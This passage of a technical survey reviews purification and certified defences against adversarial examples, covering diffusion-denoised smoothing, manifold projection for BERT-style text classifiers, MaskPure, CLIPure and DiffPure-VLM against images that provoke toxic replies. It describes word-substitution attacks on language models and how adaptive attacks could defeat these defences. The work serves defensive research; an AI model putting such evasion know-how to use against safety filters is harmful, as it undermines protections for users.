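Later work has concentrated on the classifier's response to the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

clean image + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

so an error in the noise estimate does more damage when σ is large. They draw random noise for each training image, adjust it to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise.

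The tables give certified accuracy at different L2 radii. Each accuracy is for the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single system achieves all the accuracies in a row.

| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, one pass (2022) | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
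| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure (2022) | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Classifier fine-tuned on adjusted noise (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
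| Diffusion model, one pass (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure (2022) | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Classifier fine-tuned on adjusted noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Diffusion models clearly improved on the earlier denoisers, but part of the gain comes from stronger classifiers trained on more data. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, the one-pass method's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, compared with 63.0% with the stronger classifier. The 2025 figures for CIFAR-10 are more impressive because they come from a smaller network, a ResNet-110. With that network and no fine-tuning, the one-pass method reached 23.0% at radius 1.0, about half the 46.6% in the table.

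Small differences between rows mean little. Xiao and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, and their own run of the one-pass method gave 56.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, not 63.0%. DensePure's lead over that method is therefore 8.4 or 1.6 points, depending on which figure is used. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results so far, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images and left DensePure out of their main comparisons. DensePure's figure is higher than theirs at three of the five ImageNet radii in the table.

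*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which tries to avoid using a single noise level for all inputs, still builds its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser and a classifier.

### What a small radius is worth

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one colour value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by the usual 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

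The certificate also covers other kinds of change only if they are small in the L2 norm. Moving an object slightly or smoothly altering the brightness can easily exceed the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that a better analysis of the same votes can't extend the guarantee, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same votes at x and still fail. Guarantees in other norms need different noise. Salman and colleagues give the example of uniform noise for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

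Certification also takes a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. They report 1.5 seconds per image for ImageNet, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours. DensePure needs 40 million passes through the diffusion model to certify one CIFAR-10 image.

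A defender who wants only a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies per image, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds, labelled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. An attacker can make it abstain more often with a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves the vote nearly tied. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation before the defender draws the noise, so it doesn't cover an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance.

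No later attack can overturn a certificate, though certificates can seem impractical on these figures because they take thousands of runs to rule out changes smaller than many attackers would make. Cohen and colleagues wanted to escape the "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new defence lasts until somebody finds a stronger attack. DiffPure's 70.64% was an upper bound that later attacks lowered. Apart from a small sampling error, the 65.5% certified on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 is a lower bound, so better attacks within that radius can't reduce it.

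An adversarially trained network scored 78.32% under the same L2 budget in the 2022 tests of DiffPure. The certified system's accuracy is about 13 points lower, but a stronger attack might lower the network's score and can't lower the certified accuracy. This is a good trade for a defender who knows that attackers can make only small changes, but a poor one if attackers can make larger changes, because the guarantee doesn't cover changes beyond the certified radius.

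## Projection defences for text and for vision-language models

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but can only replace a word or leave it alone. Attacks on text are therefore usually limited to changing a set number of words, and the altered text must keep its meaning. To adapt projection to text, a defender can project the embedding that a language model computes for the text, or rewrite the words.

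### Projecting the embedding

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, project a text's embedding onto the data manifold. They protect classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, language models that can represent a whole text as one embedding.

Their generative model is an InfoGAN, a GAN whose generator G receives a discrete code c as well as the usual random numbers z. Nguyen and Luu assume that natural embeddings form several separate pieces, and the code lets the generator jump from one piece to another. Nobody knows the number of pieces in advance, so training also adjusts how often each code occurs, and superfluous codes drop out. A further network, Q, learns to tell which code an embedding belongs to. A new text with embedding t then goes through three steps:

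1. Q chooses the code c, and with it a piece of the manifold.
2. The defence draws k random vectors z and computes G(z, c) for each.
3. The classifier receives the output closest to t instead of t itself.

The defence depends heavily on Q. If an attack moves t far enough that Q selects a piece belonging to another class, every candidate comes from the wrong class, so the projection makes the attack succeed.

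To test whether attacks move text off the manifold, Nguyen and Luu measured the distance from t to its projection for IMDB film reviews. For all three language models, attacked reviews lay clearly further from their projections than natural ones. Reviews with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms lay about as far away as natural ones, so replacing words doesn't by itself move the embedding off the manifold.

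This is a better control than Song and colleagues had for images, where random noise also made pictures improbable. But the classifier predicts the label from the embedding, so a successful attack has to move the embedding across a decision boundary. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may leave the embedding between two classes, where few natural reviews lie, even though the text could still read like an ordinary review.

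The table gives BERT's accuracy without and with the defence on news articles (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (Yelp). The last three columns show accuracy under automatic attacks that replace words. These attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news article, or about 16 of 53, and up to 10% in a review.

| Dataset | No attack | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
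| AG News | 94.4% → 94.3% | 39.2% → 70.0% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| IMDB | 92.2% → 92.2% | 6.5% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
| Yelp | 95.3% → 95.2% | 13.7% → 36.8% | 10.5% → 40.9% | 2.8% → 28.6% |

Across the three language models, the method beat all three rival defences in 23 of 27 comparisons, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, the attacks were general-purpose, query-based ones, and none was designed with knowledge of the projection.

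Searching more closely for the nearest point did not help. Drawing more candidates slightly lowered robust accuracy. Refining them by gradient descent, as Defense-GAN does, gave a robust accuracy of between 26.5% and 33.1% under BERT-Attack on IMDB, compared with 33.7% without it. Nguyen and Luu suggest that a longer search finds unlikely values of z, whose outputs lie off the true manifold. Randomness may also play a part, because with few candidates the classifier's confidence varies from one query to the next, which makes it harder for an attack to tell whether a word change has helped.

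Removing the discrete code, which lets the generator model the manifold as separate pieces, had a much larger effect. When Nguyen and Luu used a GAN without it, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3% and RoBERTa's from 51.6% to 2.9%, while clean accuracy barely changed. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' argument that a connected generator must produce bridges between classes. But the simpler GAN also lacked Q, which acts much like a second classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the bridges.

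### Do text embeddings form a manifold?

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the assumption at an earlier stage of processing. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed embedding for each. On a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within a small distance r of a given token grows roughly like rᵈ, so a log-log plot of this number against r is a straight line with slope d. Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly within a distance smaller than the estimated reach.

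| Model | Tokens | Tokens at which the test rejects a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 |

That is only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so a single true exception is enough to rule one out. The test also doesn't show that the space is smooth at the other tokens, because failing to reject the hypothesis is uninformative. The estimated dimension also varied widely. In Mistral7B, at small distances, it was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

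Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than they estimated, the surface could be smooth but sharply curved at the rejected tokens. Such a surface would hardly help a defender, since projection is stable only at distances well below the reach.

The textual manifold defence projects the embedding of a whole text after the language model has processed it, so the result does not refute it. Robinson and colleagues stress this distinction, but they also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities among the tokens persist in a typical language model's output. Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B meet the conditions on the stricter estimates of dimension, and all four models meet them on the looser ones. A defender therefore can't assume that later processing smooths out the irregularities, but nobody has run this test on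 the embeddings that Nguyen and Luu used.

### Denoising the hidden state

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, put a small diffusion model inside the classifier. It sits between the encoder, which turns a text into a hidden state with one embedding per token, and the final layer, which returns the label. They first train the encoder and final layer adversarially, then freeze them and train the diffusion model to remove Gaussian noise from the hidden states of natural texts.

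To classify a text, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of the text's hidden state and adds slight noise (standard deviation 0.01) to each. It runs five denoising steps on every copy, averages the results and passes the average to the final layer. Running only the small diffusion model ten times takes much less compute than running the whole classifier ten times.

The table shows what each part of the method contributes on AG News. The TextBugger attack can alter characters within words. Clean accuracy was 95.0% with adversarial training alone and 94.8% with the full method.

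| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% |
| DiffuseDef without denoising | 57.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| DiffuseDef without averaging | 64.2% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| DiffuseDef without adversarial training | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

Denoising clearly matters, but it's doubtful that it works by undoing the attack. DiffuseDef reduced the average distance between the hidden states of clean and attacked texts by only 15%, from 12.53 with adversarial training alone to 10.66, whereas a perfect repair would reduce it to zero. Li, Zhou and colleagues also attribute the gain to random variation in the output, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the words that matter most. Successful attacks on AG News needed about twice as many queries as without DiffuseDef.

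An attacker who can see the network's parameters and gradients doesn't depend on queries in this way. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested DiffuseDef against two attacks that use this access. Its accuracy was 59.4% and 68.1% on AG News, and 50.3% and 28.2% on IMDB, where it had been at least 82% under the query-based attacks. DiffuseDef still did much better than adversarial training alone, which scored 15.5% and 3.4% on IMDB. Both attacks are older than DiffuseDef, so neither was designed to defeat it.

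### Masking and refilling words

Other purifiers rewrite the text. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, hide some of the words and fill the gaps with a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words. These two steps correspond to adding noise and then removing it. Li and colleagues found that a single rewritten version gave little protection and that the defence needed several.

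*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) interprets random rewriting as projecting an attacked text back onto the manifold of normal examples. It uses this idea to detect attacks, which only requires telling off-manifold texts from normal ones.

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, refined the rewriting method:

1. Make 11 copies of the text and mask a random 30% of the tokens in each.
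2. Fill the gaps with a masked language model trained on texts of the same kind.
3. Classify every copy and combine the answers.

The classifier needs no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 AG News articles for three ways of combining the answers. The DeepWordBug attack alters individual characters.

| Output of the defence | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
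| No defence | 95.9% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Average of the 11 sets of probabilities | 95.6–96.3% | 68.9% | 53.5% |
| Share of the 11 votes for each class | 95.6–95.9% | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| Winning class only | 95.6–95.7% | 87.8% | 84.0% |

The defences in the last two rows always give the same label for the same 11 votes. They differ only in whether an attacker sees the vote count, such as nine to two. Hiding the count raised accuracy under TextFooler by almost 15 points. This gain must come from depriving the attack of feedback, much as gradient masking does for images, rather than from better repair. Gietz and Kalita conclude that researchers need attacks that can cope with majority votes.

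On IMDB, MaskPure's best version scored 78% under DeepWordBug and 64% under TextFooler. Those figures come from only 100 reviews, so each has a sampling error of eight or nine points.

Gietz and Kalita also give a robustness certificate. If an attacker replaces d words, the copies in which all d are masked are the same as they would have been without the attack. With a masking rate m, these make up a fraction of about mᵈ of the copies. If correct answers from these copies alone make up more than half of all votes, the attack can't change the result.

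This condition is hard to meet. At the 30% rate used in the main tests, a single changed word stays visible in 70% of the copies, so the theorem can't certify anything. Certifying one word requires a rate above 50%, and certifying two requires about 71%. Gietz and Kalita report median certificates of one word at rates from 10% to 50%, and of two words at 60% and 70%, which are larger than their theorem allows.

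### What the absence of attacks means

Alotaibi and Ahmed (June 2026) surveyed diffusion-based attacks and defences in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. They found no published adaptive attack that had broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, and called the existing defences "unaudited". This reflects a lack of tests and is not evidence of robustness. DiffPure also looked strong until other researchers attacked it with accurate gradients. An adaptive test of DiffuseDef would differentiate through the denoising steps and average over the random noise. A test of MaskPure would at least have to estimate the vote shares that the defence conceals.

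### Purifying CLIP's embeddings

CLIP, the vision-language model that Salvatore and colleagues examined, can classify a picture without special training by comparing the picture's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, ICLR 2025) purifies the picture's embedding rather than its pixels.

CLIPure-Diff and CLIPure-Cos both move an image's CLIP embedding towards values that are more probable for natural images. CLIPure-Diff estimates that probability with a diffusion model that was trained on CLIP embeddings and comes from the image generator DALL-E 2. CLIPure-Cos treats an embedding as more natural the closer it is to the embedding of the unfinished prompt "a photo of a.". Because it uses no generative model, it runs hundreds of times faster than purifiers that need one.

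Zhang, Bi and colleagues chose this space because attacked and clean images differ far more there than in pixel space. They compared estimated probabilities for clean and attacked versions of 512 ImageNet pictures, using AutoAttack against plain CLIP. Such an attack is designed to disturb the embedding, so a large difference is expected, and an attacker who knew about the purifier could try to keep the embedding looking normal. The paper's theory gives only a lower limit on the risk of a failed purification. A larger difference between clean and attacked images lowers that limit, but the risk could still be high.

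Under AutoAttack, CLIPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.1% with a budget of 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best previous method in the comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, it was 72.6%, compared with 59.6%. Zhang, Bi and colleagues call AutoAttack an adaptive attack, meaning one in which the attacker knows of the defence, but AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks and is adaptive only if its gradients pass through the purification as well as through CLIP.

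The geometry of CLIPure-Cos gives a reason for caution. Let z be the picture's embedding, u that of the unfinished prompt and w_c that of the prompt for class c, all of length 1. The gradient of the similarity between z and u is a combination of z and u, so however many steps the purifier takes, its output has the form a·z + b·u. If a is positive, the classifier then ranks the classes by

z · w_c + (b/a) · (u · w_c)

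The first term is the score without purification. The second is a bonus for each class, which depends on the picture only through the factor b/a, and that factor is the same for every class. If the bonus for "dog" exceeds that for "cat", purification makes it harder to get a dog classified as a cat and easier to get a cat classified as a dog. The factor can vary between pictures, so this doesn't prove that the defence fails, but such a bonus seems unlikely to protect all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. The argument doesn't apply to CLIPure-Diff, whose diffusion model can move the embedding in any direction.

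### Models that answer in words

Other vision-language models take an image and text as input and reply in text, so an altered image can lead to a harmful reply as well as a wrong label. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) propose DiffPure-VLM, which purifies the image with DiffPure before the model processes it. They expect DiffPure to turn the adversarial pattern into something like Gaussian noise, rather than return the image to the data manifold, and they train the model to tolerate such noise.

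The training adjusts only the part of the model that processes images. It uses 2,000 examples of safe behaviour and 4,467 general tasks, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15 to 70% of the images. Wang, Zuo and colleagues gave three models 1,200 text prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, each paired with an image. The table shows the share of toxic replies before and after training, both with clean images and with images that had random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added.

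| Model | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% → 29.9% | 57.2% → 34.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.7% → 43.6% | 60.1% → 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% → 16.0% | 44.1% → 16.5% |

Before training, noise alone made all three models less safe, which matters for any purifier that leaves noise behind. After training, noise made little difference to two of them and raised InternVL2's share by less than five points. On a test of general usefulness with clean images, InternVL2's score fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA's from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4's hardly changed.

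No attacker chose the noise in these tests, so they support only the second half of the method. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report that the full combination also greatly weakens optimised perturbations of various strengths. To show that this protection is robust, they would have to test it against an attack that targets the diffusion model and the noise-trained model together, because what remains of a perturbation designed to survive purification may not resemble random noise.

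The "clean image" column also shows a limit of purification. The untrained models gave toxic replies to between 34.8% and 57.7% of the prompts even when the pictures were unaltered. A perfect purifier would leave those pictures unchanged, so the replies would be the same. Training on examples of safe behaviour did lower the figures.

Purifying the words would not solve this problem either. A harmful request in ordinary language is natural text, so a purifier has nothing off-manifold to remove, and if it preserves the text's meaning, it also preserves the request. The same is true of an unaltered photograph with harmful content. The model has understood both inputs correctly, so the defence has to act on how the model responds.
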